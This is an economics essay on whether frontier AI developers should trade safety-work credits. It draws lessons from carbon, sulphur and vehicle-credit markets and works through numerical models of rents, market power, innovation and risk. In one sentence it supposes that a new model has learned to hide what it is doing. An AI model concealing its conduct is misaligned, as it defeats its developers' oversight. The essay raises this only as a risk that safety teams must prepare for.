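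European power companies gained a purer windfall when the European Union began trading carbon allowances in 2005. Governments gave them most of their allowances for free. If an allowance for one tonne of carbon dioxide sells for €20, a coal-fired station that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses up €18 of allowances for each megawatt-hour it generates. The company could have sold those allowances, so it will generate electricity only if the price covers the €18 as well as the coal, even though the allowances cost it nothing.

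In *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006), Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60% and 100% of the value of their allowances to customers. At those rates, electricity in the example would cost €11 to €18 more per megawatt-hour, and the company would keep the difference. The power companies received their allowances largely because they had polluted in the past, whereas Tesla had to sell electric cars to earn its credits. A government that gave away computing permits according to past use would reward AI developers in the same way as the power companies.

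Companies will also spend money to win such gifts. In the two-firm example, moving one unit of the legal duty from A to B is worth $15 million to A, because A then has one more credit to sell, so A would rationally spend up to that much lobbying for it. Hanley (2010) points out in *The Effects of Rent Seeking* that lobbying over tradable permits can affect the number of permits as well as who gets them. If developers persuaded a government to reduce the total duty, they would each gain and the public would bear more risk.

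### When one trader can move the price

So far A and B have taken the price of a credit as given. The economist Robert Hahn showed in 1984 what happens when one firm is large enough to change it. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, sets out Hahn's model in two stages. The large firm first decides how many permits to buy or sell, and a group of small firms then trades at the price that clears the market.

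Let A be the large firm, and let B stand for a group of small firms with the same combined costs as before. If A sells *x* credits, B does 10 − *x* units of its own work. B's marginal cost, and therefore the price of a credit, is 3(10 − *x*), or 30 − 3*x*. Each extra credit that A sells lowers the price of all its credits by $3 million. A's revenue is 30*x* − 3*x*², so one more credit adds only 30 − 6*x* to it. A will sell credits until that amount equals its own marginal cost:

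30 − 6*x* = 10 + *x*, which gives *x* = 20/7, or about 2.9.

A sells 2.9 credits instead of 5, and the price rises from $15 million to $21.4 million. A's rent rises from $12.5 million to $28.6 million, while B's gain from trade falls from $37.5 million to $12.2 million. Together they gain about $41 million instead of $50 million. A's market power makes the safety work more expensive and shifts some of the gains from B to A, but the total amount of work stays at 20 units.

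Hahn's main finding concerns the first allocation, meaning how the law divides the duty before anyone trades. A can profit from moving the price only if it buys or sells. If the law requires 15 units from A and 5 from B, which is the cheapest split, A does neither. If the law requires more than 15 from A, A becomes a buyer and limits its purchases to keep the price low.

| Units owed by A and B | A's trade if it takes the price as given | A's trade if it can move the price | Price of a credit, $ million | Total cost of the work, $ million |
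|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Sells 5 | Sells 2.9 | 21.4 | 159 |
| 15 and 5 | None | None | 15.0 | 150 |
| 18 and 2 | Buys 3 | Buys 1.7 | 11.1 | 153 |

(The last two columns assume that A can move the price.)

With price-taking firms, the starting split affects only who pays for the work, but with a dominant firm it also affects who does the work and what it costs. A regulator could prevent this by starting from the cheapest split, but it would need to know each firm's costs, and trading was attractive mainly because the regulator wouldn't need to know them. Montero adds that politics would usually keep a government from adjusting the split even if it knew those costs.

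Frontier AI has several large developers, and economists have less to say about that case than about a market with one. Montero reports that four firms received 43% of the allowances for the first phase of the American sulphur market, but those firms could also trade with many smaller ones. Frontier AI has few small firms for the large ones to trade with, and one common model of several large traders is unreliable in such a market. In Montero's example with an almost negligible group of small firms, the model predicts that two large firms will hardly trade, and that the work will cost twice as much as if they had bargained with each other.

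David Malueg and Andrew Yates (2009) modeled markets in which every trader is large, such as a few paper mills and treatment plants that share a river. Each firm tells a market-maker how much it would buy or sell at each price. Buyers understate what credits are worth to them and sellers overstate their costs, so the firms trade less than they should, though the problem shrinks as more firms join. But Montero shows that this prediction depends on how the model restricts the firms' bids. If firms could bid more freely, there would probably be many possible outcomes, including a perfectly competitive one. A regulator of six developers therefore has good reason to expect too little trade, but can't predict from theory how large the shortfall would be.

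### Buying credits to hurt a rival

Hahn's dominant firm only wants to cut its own compliance costs. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, considered a firm that also wants to weaken its competitors. Suppose a third firm, C, has 5 spare credits. B would pay up to $112.5 million for them, the cost of doing its last 5 units itself. If B's higher costs and slower releases would bring A another $130 million in profit, A can outbid B and leave the credits unused.

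This would increase total safety work, since B would have to do all 10 of its units, but it would harm competition and the customers who would pay higher prices for AI. In market experiments with one dominant trader and several small ones, the dominant trader has repeatedly used permits to raise its profits and exclude rivals, and the losses can outweigh the savings that trading was meant to bring.

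How much A can harm B depends on the kind of scheme. Under baseline-and-credit, B can always do the work itself or pay the fine, which limits how much A can raise B's costs. Under a fixed cap on computing power, B could not legally train its model without permits, so A could keep B out of the market by buying enough of them.

### Would AI developers sell to each other?

Only about half a dozen companies would trade frontier safety obligations. The sellers would depend on what the law counted toward the obligation. If it counted safety research, the likely sellers would be Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have published a great deal of it. The likely buyers would include xAI and perhaps Meta. There would then be two or three sellers, each competing directly with every buyer.

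If A sells 5 credits to B, the two firms save $50 million between them. But suppose the credits also let B release a model earlier, which adds $100 million to B's profit and takes $180 million from A's. The sale would then leave the firms $30 million worse off in total, and no price would make both better off. This is quite plausible because competition lowers prices, so part of what A loses goes to customers rather than to B. The leader is less likely to sell when the race is closer.

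If a second seller, C, will sell to B anyway, A loses the $180 million whatever it does, so it may as well take the payment. This probably helps to explain why Tesla sold credits to direct competitors. Other companies had credits for sale, and Tesla lost few sales of its own by helping General Motors comply. A market for AI safety credits might produce no trades with one seller but work reasonably well with three, unless the three agreed to withhold credits.

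Developers already sell each other computing power, which is at least as valuable as compliance. In June 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI had agreed to rent computing power from Google. In August 2025 news reports described a similar six-year deal between Meta and Google, worth more than $10 billion. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. These deals show that close rivals will trade when enough money is at stake, but Google also had other reasons to sell. It has a cloud business to run, it owns part of Anthropic, and Amazon or Microsoft would gladly have taken these customers if it had refused them.

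Developers have been more guarded about their models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though Wired reported that Anthropic would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan had told TechCrunch that June that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. Selling a rival a credit that let it release a model sooner would be more like selling it access to a model than renting it spare chips.

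Competition law would do little about a single company that refused to sell. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that, with narrow exceptions, even a monopolist can choose whom it deals with. European law can force a dominant company to supply a rival, but usually only if the rival cannot do without the product and the refusal would eliminate competition. A permit under a fixed cap might pass that test, but a credit rarely would, because the rival could do the safety work itself.

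Buying credits to exclude a rival would also be hard to punish in the United States. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused the timber company Weyerhaeuser of bidding up log prices to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court ruled that the sawmill had to show that the high bids made Weyerhaeuser sell its own products at a loss, and that Weyerhaeuser was likely to recover the money later. An AI developer with billions in revenue could buy $75 million of spare credits without coming near a loss.

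The law is much stricter about firms that act together. Sellers would break both American and European law if they agreed on a price or agreed not to supply a particular developer. Ordinary negotiations carry some risk too, because a developer that asks for 5 credits by March reveals something about its next release to a rival. A neutral exchange that matched buyers with sellers would reduce this risk, but with six traders the seller could often guess who was buying.

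### Ways to limit the rent

Auctions are the usual remedy for windfalls from free allowances. If a government gives a developer 10 permits that trade at $15 million each, it gives away $150 million that it could have raised at auction and spent on safety research. The developer has the same incentive to economise on permits either way, because using a free permit still means giving up the chance to sell it. The EU has made most power companies buy their allowances since 2013.

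Six bidders at an auction can hold down the price by each asking for fewer allowances than they want, so the government would need to set a minimum price. Auctions also work only for allowances that a government issues, and under baseline-and-credit the government has nothing to sell.

For credits, the most direct remedy is a tighter baseline. In the case where A would do 15 units anyway, suppose the law requires 15 from A and 10 from B. A must now do new work to earn a credit. If both firms take the price as given, A does 18.75 units and B does 6.25, so trading no longer reduces total safety work, which stays at 25 units. A receives about $70 million for work that costs it about $63 million. Its rent falls from $75 million to $7 million, but both firms still gain from trading.

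But A will anticipate the new baseline. If a regulator raises each developer's duty to match its past performance, a developer that does more this year will have to do more next year, so it may decide to do less. A common baseline, set at the best current practice, avoids punishing the leader in this way, but it would cost B more, and B would lobby against it.

Expiry dates limit the use of old surpluses. American fuel-economy credits last five model years, which would be far too long for AI, because a developer could use tests of a long-retired model to avoid testing a much more capable one. A one-year life would also make it expensive to hoard credits to keep them from a rival. But short lives reduce the reward for early work, and a firm with credits about to expire will sell them for very little, which makes it cheap for others to fall short of their obligations that year.

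Published prices would help a regulator find rents, though they would not remove them. A price close to zero suggests that firms already do more than the law requires and that the baseline is too low. Publishing prices would also spare developers the guesswork that car makers have faced because prices were secret.

In a market with very few sellers, though, publishing prices can raise them. In 1993, hoping to encourage competition, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete companies charged individual customers. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because each company could now see when a rival had undercut it. A regulator of AI credits could reduce this risk by requiring developers to report every trade to it in full but publishing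 only average prices, some months late.

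## What buying credits does to firms that lag

Trading rewards firms that are good at safety work, but it can leave the others with less reason to improve. Without trading, firm B has to do its tenth unit of safety work itself, at a cost of almost $30 million, so it will look hard for a cheaper technique. Once it can buy a credit for $15 million, it compares the cost of any new technique with the credit price instead of its own high cost.

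### What a better technique is worth

Suppose A and B are in a large market and cannot move the price of $15 million. B then finds a technique that lowers its marginal cost from 3*q* to 2*q*. Without trading, the cost of B's 10 units falls from $150 million to $100 million, so the technique is worth $50 million.

With trading, B was doing only 5 units itself, and the technique makes those 5 units $12.5 million cheaper. B will also do another 2.5 units instead of buying them, which saves a further $6.25 million, so the technique is worth $18.75 million in total. If it costs $30 million to develop, B will develop it without trading but not with trading.

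Trading has the opposite effect on A. Without trading, a technique that halves A's marginal cost, from *q* to *q*/2, saves $25 million on the 10 units that A owes. With trading, A would expand from 15 units to 30 and sell 20 credits instead of 5. Its net cost of $37.5 million would become a profit of $75 million, so the technique is worth $112.5 million. In a large market, trading moves the incentive to innovate from buyers to sellers.

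The market for frontier AI credits would be small, so A's extra credits would push the price down. If A and B are the only traders, and both still take the price as given, A's technique lowers the price to about $8.6 million. A gains $25.3 million, barely more than it would have gained with no market. B gains $39 million from cheaper credits without improving anything.

| Value to the firm that develops the technique, $ million | No trading | Large market, price stays at 15 | A and B alone, both take the price as given | A and B alone, A holds back credits |
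|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's marginal cost falls from 3*q* to 2*q* | 50 | 18.75 | 23.6 | 41.8 |
| A's marginal cost falls from *q* to *q*/2 | 25 | 112.5 | 25.3 | 44.5 |

The last column assumes that A restricts its sales to keep the price up, as Hahn's dominant firm does. B then does more of the work itself and keeps more of its incentive to improve, so market power is good for innovation in this example.

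The value of B's technique also depends on which firm improves first. If A does, and both firms take the credit price as given, the technique is worth only $9.5 million, because credits have already become cheap.

### Why economists disagree

David Malueg's 1989 paper *Emission Credit Trading and the Incentive to Adopt New Pollution Abatement Technology* showed that trading can reduce a buyer's incentive to adopt a better technique, as it does for B. Malueg pointed out that the usual argument that trading encourages innovation, because it pays firms to do more than the law requires, holds only for sellers.

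The same year, Scott Milliman and Raymond Prince reached a more favourable result in *Firm Incentives to Promote Technological Change in Pollution Control*. They ranked policies by how much an industry would save if every firm adopted a new technique. Auctioned permits came first, then taxes on pollution and subsidies for reducing it, with free permits and fixed standards last.

Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, explains that this ranking is flawed because an industry's total saving isn't the same as one firm's reason to adopt. Under permits, each firm that adopts lowers the permit price, so the next firm has less to gain from adopting and may prefer to buy cheap permits. Assuming that every firm adopts ignores this effect.

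Till Requate and Wolfram Unold (2003) therefore let the number of adopters depend on the policy. In their model, identical firms can pay a fixed cost for a technique that makes each unit of pollution cheaper to avoid. If the fixed cost is very low, everyone adopts under any policy, and if it is very high, nobody does. In between, only some firms adopt under permits, because their adoption lowers the permit price and the rest free-ride on that lower price. Under a tax, the price of polluting doesn't change, so more firms adopt. Under a fixed standard, either all firms adopt or none do, depending on how strict it is. Over a considerable range of costs, both taxes and standards lead more firms to adopt than permits do.

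More adoption isn't always better, since a tax can push firms into buying equipment that costs more than the damage it prevents. *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology* (Requate and Unold, 2001) found a similar pattern among firms with different costs. If the regulator sets a limit on total pollution before the technique appears, permits lead to too little investment and taxes lead to too much. A regulator who knows about the technique in advance can avoid both mistakes, but a regulator of frontier AI would rarely know that early.

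These models mostly assume the technique already exists. In *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous*, a 1998 draft of a paper published in 2003, Fischer, Parry and Pizer also modelled the decision to invent it. They found that taxes, auctioned permits and free permits could each perform much better than the other two, depending on how easily other firms could imitate the invention, what it cost, how many firms there were, and how much society gained from further cuts in pollution. *Regulatory Choice with Pollution and Innovation* contrasts this with the work of Milliman and Prince, who focused mainly on who captures the rent from an innovation.

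Requate's survey also covers Juan-Pablo Montero's 2002 model of a few competing firms. In that model, a firm that cuts its compliance costs makes permits cheaper for its rivals, which then expand. The firm therefore invests less in cutting those costs than it might under a fixed standard. AI developers would have the same reason to invest less, since they compete much more directly than power stations do.

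### Refineries, power stations and carbon

The closest real test comes from American oil refineries. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (2003), Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell followed refineries from 1971 to 1995, as the government phased out leaded petrol. Refineries could replace lead by installing equipment that raised petrol's octane rating another way. They faced individual limits at first, and for several years in the 1980s they could also trade lead credits.

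Tighter limits led more refineries to install the equipment. Trading widened the gap in installation between refineries with low costs, the likely sellers, and those with high costs, the likely buyers. The two-firm example predicts the same shift. Kerr and Newell regard this shift as a success because the equipment went where it was most worthwhile. The scheme is a good match for AI duties in one respect, since de Vries, Dijkstra and McGinty (2011) class it as credit trading, not cap-and-trade. But the scheme lasted only a few years, and a refinery that never learned to use the equipment was not a growing danger to anyone.

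Margaret Taylor's *Innovation under Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2012) found less innovation under trading in the American markets for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Patenting of the main pollution-control technologies peaked before trading began and reached its lowest point a few years into it. Allowances were cheaper than analysts had expected, and power companies had banked many of them. According to R&D World's summary of the study, the targets stayed the same even though they cost less to meet than expected and new science favoured tightening them. Cheap allowances give sellers as well as buyers less reason to innovate, so Taylor's result may reflect weak targets more than trading itself.

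Patent counts can also hide differences in what the inventions do. David Popp showed in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) that inventors patented more sulphur scrubbers under the older rules, which required new plants to install them, than after the 1990 law introduced trading. But the earlier inventions mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run, while the later ones helped them remove more sulphur.

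Europe's carbon market did better. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre, in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), matched about 3,400 regulated firms with similar firms whose plants fell outside the scheme. They estimated that the market raised regulated firms' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting. Because these firms held few of Europe's low-carbon patents, the market raised the European total by only about 1%. The comparison firms faced no carbon limit, so the study can't show whether an equally strict fixed rule would have led to more patents. It also doesn't show whether the extra patents came from firms that bought allowances or firms that sold them.

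### What credit buyers did with their own electric cars

California's electric-car mandate probably encouraged invention. *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Andrew Burke, Kenneth Kurani and E. J. Kenney, 2000) reported that patents related to electric vehicles increased after the state adopted the mandate in 1990. The increase came long before Tesla had credits to sell, so any effect on patents came from the requirement rather than from trading.

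Ben Dror, An and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating California's Zero-Emission Vehicle (ZEV) Credits and Trading Mechanism*, are more enthusiastic about trading. They write that it funds young electric-car companies and gives every car maker an added incentive to develop cleaner vehicles. The first claim fits Tesla's early history, but the second is doubtful for makers that buy credits. Their incentive comes from the quota, and trading weakens it by giving them a cheaper way to comply. The paper also reports that no maker had broken the mandate in 17 years. Because makers can comply by buying credits, that record is little evidence of which ones are falling behind.

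Fiat Chrysler looks like firm B. In 2014 its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, asked the public not to buy the electric Fiat 500e because the company lost $14,000 on each one. It stopped selling the car in America in 2019, and planned to spend about €2 billion on European and American credits between 2019 and 2021. It then merged with PSA, the maker of Peugeot, to form Stellantis. Within months Stellantis announced that PSA's electric technology would let it meet Europe's limits without credits from Tesla. Fiat Chrysler had caught up by merging with a company that had already developed the technology. In America, where PSA sold no cars, Stellantis offered no battery-electric car until 2024, although its plug-in hybrid Jeep sold well.

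Toyota, which has also bought credits, had other reasons to delay selling battery cars. Between 2012 and 2014 it sold about 2,500 electric RAV4s in California, with batteries and motors from Tesla. It then concentrated on hybrids and hydrogen cars, and offered no mass-market battery car in America until 2022. Toyota's leaders argued publicly that hybrids were the better investment, and the company earned record profits from them. It might well have made the same choice even if it had been unable to buy credits.

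A firm that buys many credits is not necessarily lagging. Reuters reported in 2025 that General Motors had spent $3.5 billion on credits since 2022, but the company was also America's second-largest seller of electric cars that year, with about 170,000 sold. It needed credits largely because it also sells many pickup trucks.

Buying credits can also be prudent, because it lets a firm put off a large investment until it knows more about demand. Ford invested heavily in its own electric models, and in December 2025 it announced $19.5 billion in charges as it cut them back. For AI, this argument works only if a developer that puts off safety investment also puts off its dangerous models, but a credit would let it release them.

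Under China's dual-credit scheme, a maker whose petrol cars burn too much fuel can cover the shortfall with credits from electric and plug-in cars, including credits bought from rivals. In 2021 Reuters reported that Volkswagen's joint venture with the Chinese company FAW had agreed to buy credits from Tesla. Volkswagen was launching its own electric models in China, but they sold poorly. In 2023 it paid about $700 million for a stake in the Chinese maker Xpeng, and the two companies began developing cars together. Like Fiat Chrysler, Volkswagen eventually bought expertise as well as credits. Chinese buyers of electric cars also received subsidies until the end of 2022, so it is hard to tell how much trading contributed to the country's rapid progress.

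China revised the scheme in 2023 so that regulators could take surplus credits off the market when supply far exceeded demand. Such a rule protects the incentive to innovate on both sides by limiting the kind of price drop that cut A's reward from $112.5 million to $25.3 million.

### Do credit payments drain the buyer?

NHTSA complained that paying for credits leaves the buyers less money for their own investment, though it also asked for comment on how far credits had changed what automakers do to comply.

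But buying credits saves car maker L, from the fuel-economy example, at least $60 million compared with paying the fine or improving its own cars, so L has more to invest. L would be better off without credits only if the standard were so weak that L didn't need them. NHTSA proposed such a standard, but it would give L no regulatory reason to improve its cars.

The sums are also modest for a large company. General Motors spent roughly $1 billion a year on credits, compared with capital spending of more than $10 billion. The better objection is that credits reduce L's incentive to invest in fuel economy, even though they leave it with more money to do so.

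None of this proves that trading kept any car maker behind. Firms buy credits because they are behind, so buyers would lag even if trading had no effect on them. Weak rules can also keep firms behind, as with the luxury car makers that paid fines before trading began.

A convincing study would compare firms that were equally far behind and faced equally strict standards and penalties, but only some of which could buy credits. Access to credits would have to depend on something unrelated to the firms' own plans. The study would then track the firms' own efforts, such as research spending, hiring engineers and improving their cars. If trading held buyers back, firms without access to credits should have improved faster, rather than only paying more fines.

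CAFE offers a partial test, because carmakers can use bought credits to meet its other standards but not the minimum for domestic cars. If trading discourages improvement, a maker that falls short of both kinds of standard should improve its domestic cars faster than its imports or trucks. Ending trading now would be a poor test, because the fine for missing the standards is already zero.

### Would an AI developer lose its safety expertise?

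With trading, B does half as much safety work itself, so it would probably keep a smaller team. But suppose B must also pay a fixed amount to keep any safety team, for managers, secure test facilities and specialists it can't hire by the hour. Doing 5 units and buying 5 costs B $112.5 million plus that fixed amount, while buying all 10 costs $150 million. If the fixed amount is more than $37.5 million, B's cheapest choice is to close the team and buy all 10 units.

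Expertise can fade quickly when people stop using it. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost roughly 40% of its production experience each year while building the L-1011 airliner. If safety expertise faded at the same rate, a developer that relied entirely on bought credits for three years would keep about a fifth of its original expertise. Testing AI models is very different from building aircraft, and written procedures and software tools may last longer. But safety methods also go out of date as models change, which could speed up the loss.

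This would matter much more for AI than it did for cars. A car maker that falls behind on batteries mainly loses sales, and it can merge with a rival or buy a stake in one over a year or two. An AI developer may discover that its newest model can help with a cyberattack, or has learned to hide what it is doing, and then have only weeks to respond. It would need people who already know the model, working tools for testing and monitoring it, and managers used to delaying a release when the safety team objects, and credits from earlier years provide none of these. The developer also has too little reason to prepare, because other people would bear most of the damage.

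However, B may find safety work expensive because it does the work badly, and a rule that forces B to do 10 units may produce 10 poor ones. If B learned A's methods, both firms could be safer even though B did less of the work.

Safety methods already spread between developers. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published its own version that December, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI followed in 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Developers did all this without a credit market, and such a market might discourage some of it.

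Suppose A publishes a method that lowers B's marginal cost from 3*q* to 2*q*. Without trading, publishing doesn't raise A's compliance costs. If the two firms trade and take the price as given, B buys fewer credits at a lower price, and A loses about $7 million. A could license the method to B instead. B would gain $23.6 million, more than enough to cover A's loss, but other developers and outside researchers might never see the method.

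B would also need people who could use the method. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise and apply outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows, which it learns partly through its own research. Toyota had Tesla's batteries and motors in 2012 but took a decade to offer a mass-market electric car in America, although it was also in no hurry. A developer without a safety team could download A's testing software but might not notice when the results were wrong.

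A limit on purchases would reduce these problems. Suppose B may buy at most 2 of its 10 units at $15 million each. Trading then saves B $24 million instead of $37.5 million. But the technique that lowers its marginal cost to 2*q* is now worth $32 million, which is more than the $30 million it costs to develop, so B will develop it. B will also have to keep a team that can do at least 8 units.

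## When trading leaves total risk unchanged and when it raises it

Even if firm B kept its safety team and all its expertise, its purchase of credits could make the public less safe. After the trade, A does 15 units of safety work and B does 5, which may protect the public less than 10 units each would, even though the total is the same.

### Why carbon is an easy case

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two and stays there far longer. Each firm's emissions are also tiny compared with what is already in the air, so the harm per tonne doesn't depend on how much a firm emits. A regulator therefore only needs to know how much each firm emits to let firms trade tonne for tonne.

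Extra safety work by one AI developer doesn't fully replace work that another skips. If developer B skips a test of whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen, B's model remains untested however thoroughly developer A tests its own. A's second round of tests will also probably find less than its first, because a sensible team looks for the most serious problems first. If each developer owes ten units of work and A does five of B's, the trade replaces B's sixth to tenth units with A's eleventh to fifteenth, which are likely to be worth less.

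### Two firms that protect only their own models

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let each firm's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe be

*p* = *a* × 2^(−*s*/5),

where *s* is the number of units of safety work the firm does itself and *a* is its hazard, the chance it would have with no safety work at all. Every 5 units halve the chance. Let *a* be 4% for both firms. (These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk.)

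When both firms do 10 units of work, each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. After the trade, A's chance falls to 0.5% and B's rises to 2%, so total risk is 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 2.49%. The trade raises total risk by a quarter, although total work hasn't changed.

Trading saved the firms $50 million, and a government could try to restore the lost safety by raising the requirement. With trading, the original $200 million pays for 23.1 units, but risk would be 2.15%, still higher than without trading. Returning risk to 1.99% would take about 24.8 units and cost $231 million. So if work protects only the firm that does it, one-for-one trading costs more for the same level of safety.

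Whether the trade changes total risk depends on diminishing returns. If each unit of safety work cut risk by the same number of percentage points at either firm, however much work the firm had already done, the trade would leave total risk almost unchanged.

The trade's effect on total risk also depends on which firm has the more dangerous model. If B's hazard is 8% and A's is 4%, the trade raises total risk from 2.98% to 4.48%. If the hazards are swapped, total risk is 2.98% both before and after the trade. The first 2.5 units that move from B to A lower it to 2.81%, and the next 2.5 raise it back to 2.98%.

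### Work that protects everyone

Now suppose the firms share all their safety work, so that each firm's chance depends on the total, *S*:

*p* = 4% × 2^(−*S*/10).

With 20 units in total, each firm's chance is 1% and total risk is 1.99%, whether the split is 10 and 10 or 15 and 5, so the trade is harmless. Spending the money it saves on more safety work raises *S* to 23.1 and cuts total risk to 1.61%.

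Most safety work probably lies in between. The table includes a case in which each unit protects the other firm's models half as well as the firm's own, scaled so that risk without trading is still 1.99%.

| Total yearly risk | No trading, 20 units | Trading, 20 units | Trading, 23.1 units for the original $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work protects only the firm's own models | 1.99% | 2.49% | 2.15% |
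| Same, and the buyer's model is twice as hazardous | 2.98% | 4.48% | 3.94% |
| Same, and the seller's model is twice as hazardous | 2.98% | 2.98% | 2.51% |
| Work protects the other firm half as well | 1.99% | 2.04% | 1.67% |
| Work protects both firms equally | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.61% |

When models are equally hazardous, trading adds less risk the more the safety work protects everyone's models. If the government raises the requirement to 23.1 units, trading gives a risk of 1.97%, slightly lower than without trading, even if only a tenth of each unit's benefit carries over to the other firm. If the firms keep the savings instead, risk rises to 2.32%.

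Published safety research comes closest to benefiting all developers. Guards at a data centre protect only one company, and testing one model helps only its developer unless the test reveals a weakness that other models share.

### Weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a community's protection may depend on the smallest or the largest individual contribution instead of the total. His example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

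If safety work is like the sea wall, the trade cuts protection from 10 units to 5. A has spent $62.5 million on five extra units that add no protection, yet both firms are better off financially.

Trading could easily raise total risk when an attacker can choose between firms. If firms A and B have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only one and will choose the firm with weaker security. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can likewise try several models and use whichever refuses least. No exchange rate between credits would fix this, because extra work at the stronger firm doesn't reduce the risk. The only remedy would be for the law to stop the weaker firm from cutting its own work, for instance by setting a minimum standard.

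Trading does best when only the largest contribution counts, which Hirshleifer called the best-shot case. If the world needs one good method for keeping a model under control, and the firm that finds it will publish it, 15 units at A may be more useful than 10 at each firm.

### Setting an exchange rate

Between these extremes, a regulator could require B to buy more than one credit for each unit of work it skips. Fuel-economy rules use a trading ratio like this to keep total fuel savings the same when credits move between carmakers. For AI, the ratio would have to keep total risk the same.

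In the model where work protects only the firm that does it, one more unit lowers a firm's chance of catastrophe by about 13% of its current level. More exactly, the marginal reduction is (ln 2/5) × *p*. The number of A's units that would replace one of B's is therefore

[(ln 2/5) × *p*_B] / [(ln 2/5) × *p*_A] = *p*_B / *p*_A,

ignoring the small chance that both firms cause a catastrophe in the same year. With equal hazards and 10 units each, the ratio is 1 to 1. At 15 and 5 it is 2%/0.5%, or 4 to 1. If B's model is twice as hazardous, it starts at 2 to 1 and reaches 8 to 1.

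The correct ratio therefore changes as the firms trade, which makes it awkward to write into law. A fixed ratio of 4 to 1 would prevent any trade, because B would have to pay more than $40 million for four credits to save less than $30 million. A fixed ratio of 2 to 1 works better. A would do about 12.9 units and B about 8.6. Compared with no trading, the total cost would fall from $200 million to $193 million and risk would fall to 1.88%, but the saving would be only $7 million instead of $50 million.

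Economists worked out the theory of such ratios for air pollution, where the harm depends on the wind. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, analysed a scheme that limits pollution at particular places, such as a town or a school. As Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) explain in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, the regulator estimates how much a tonne from each source adds to the pollution at each place, and every firm must hold permits for all the places it affects. If a tonne from one plant adds twice as much pollution at the school as a tonne from another, the first plant needs twice as many permits for the school per tonne.

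Trading then meets every limit at the lowest cost, but a firm may have to trade in many markets at once. Krupnick and colleagues preferred a single kind of permit, which firms could trade in any way that kept every place within its limit.

For AI, the counterpart of a place would be a kind of harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. If each kind had its own market, B could not use A's extra work on cyberattacks to cover a gap in its own work on biology. But splitting trade among six developers into three markets would leave hardly any in each. Krupnick and colleagues saw the same problem with dividing a region into many small zones.

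Ratios can be valuable when regulators have the data to set them. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimated that basing ratios on the damage from each source would have saved $310–940 million a year in the American sulphur dioxide market, where firms traded ton for ton. In a 2007 draft, they had calculated damages and ratios for nearly 10,000 sources.

Fraas and Lutter (2012), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, objected even to those estimates. They argued that in many urban counties the estimated damage from nitrogen oxides was negative, because cutting them slightly can increase ozone. Trades using ratios based on such estimates could increase emissions. Fraas and Lutter concluded that estimates for individual sources weren't ready for use in regulation.

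A regulator of AI would have much less evidence to work with than a regulator of sulphur emissions. Scientists can measure sulphur in the air and count the people who fall ill, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a 1% chance of one. The regulator would need to know how hazardous each developer's models are, how quickly more safety work reduces the risk, how much useful work each firm has done, and how far that work protects other firms' models. It would have to estimate all of this again whenever a developer released a substantially different model.

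Modest mistakes in estimating hazard might be tolerable. If B's model turned out to be twice as hazardous as the regulator thought, the 2-to-1 ratio would raise total risk only from 2.98% to 3.09%, compared with 4.48% under one-for-one trading. The regulator could also use the same hazard estimates to require more permits for riskier models under a cap on computing power.

### Have pollution markets created hot spots?

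A hot spot is a place or firm where trading concentrates harm. Californians have argued about hot spots for decades because many of the state's factories and refineries are near poor neighbourhoods.

RECLAIM, a market in permits to emit nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide around Los Angeles, began in 1994 with 392 facilities. Nitrogen oxides do more harm in some places than in others, so the regulator divided the region into two zones. Plants near the coast, where the pollution was generally worse, could buy permits only from other coastal plants, while inland plants could buy from either zone.

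Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, compared these plants with similar Californian ones still under ordinary rules. By 2004–2005, nitrogen oxide emissions had fallen about 20% more at the RECLAIM plants. The reductions did not differ significantly with the income or ethnicity of the people living nearby. A very small share of neighbourhoods got more pollution than they would have under ordinary rules, and those were slightly richer and whiter than average.

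This comparison treated people as exposed if they lived within a mile or two of a plant, but wind carries the pollution much further. When wind is taken into account and power stations are left out, lower-income areas seem to have received smaller reductions than richer ones.

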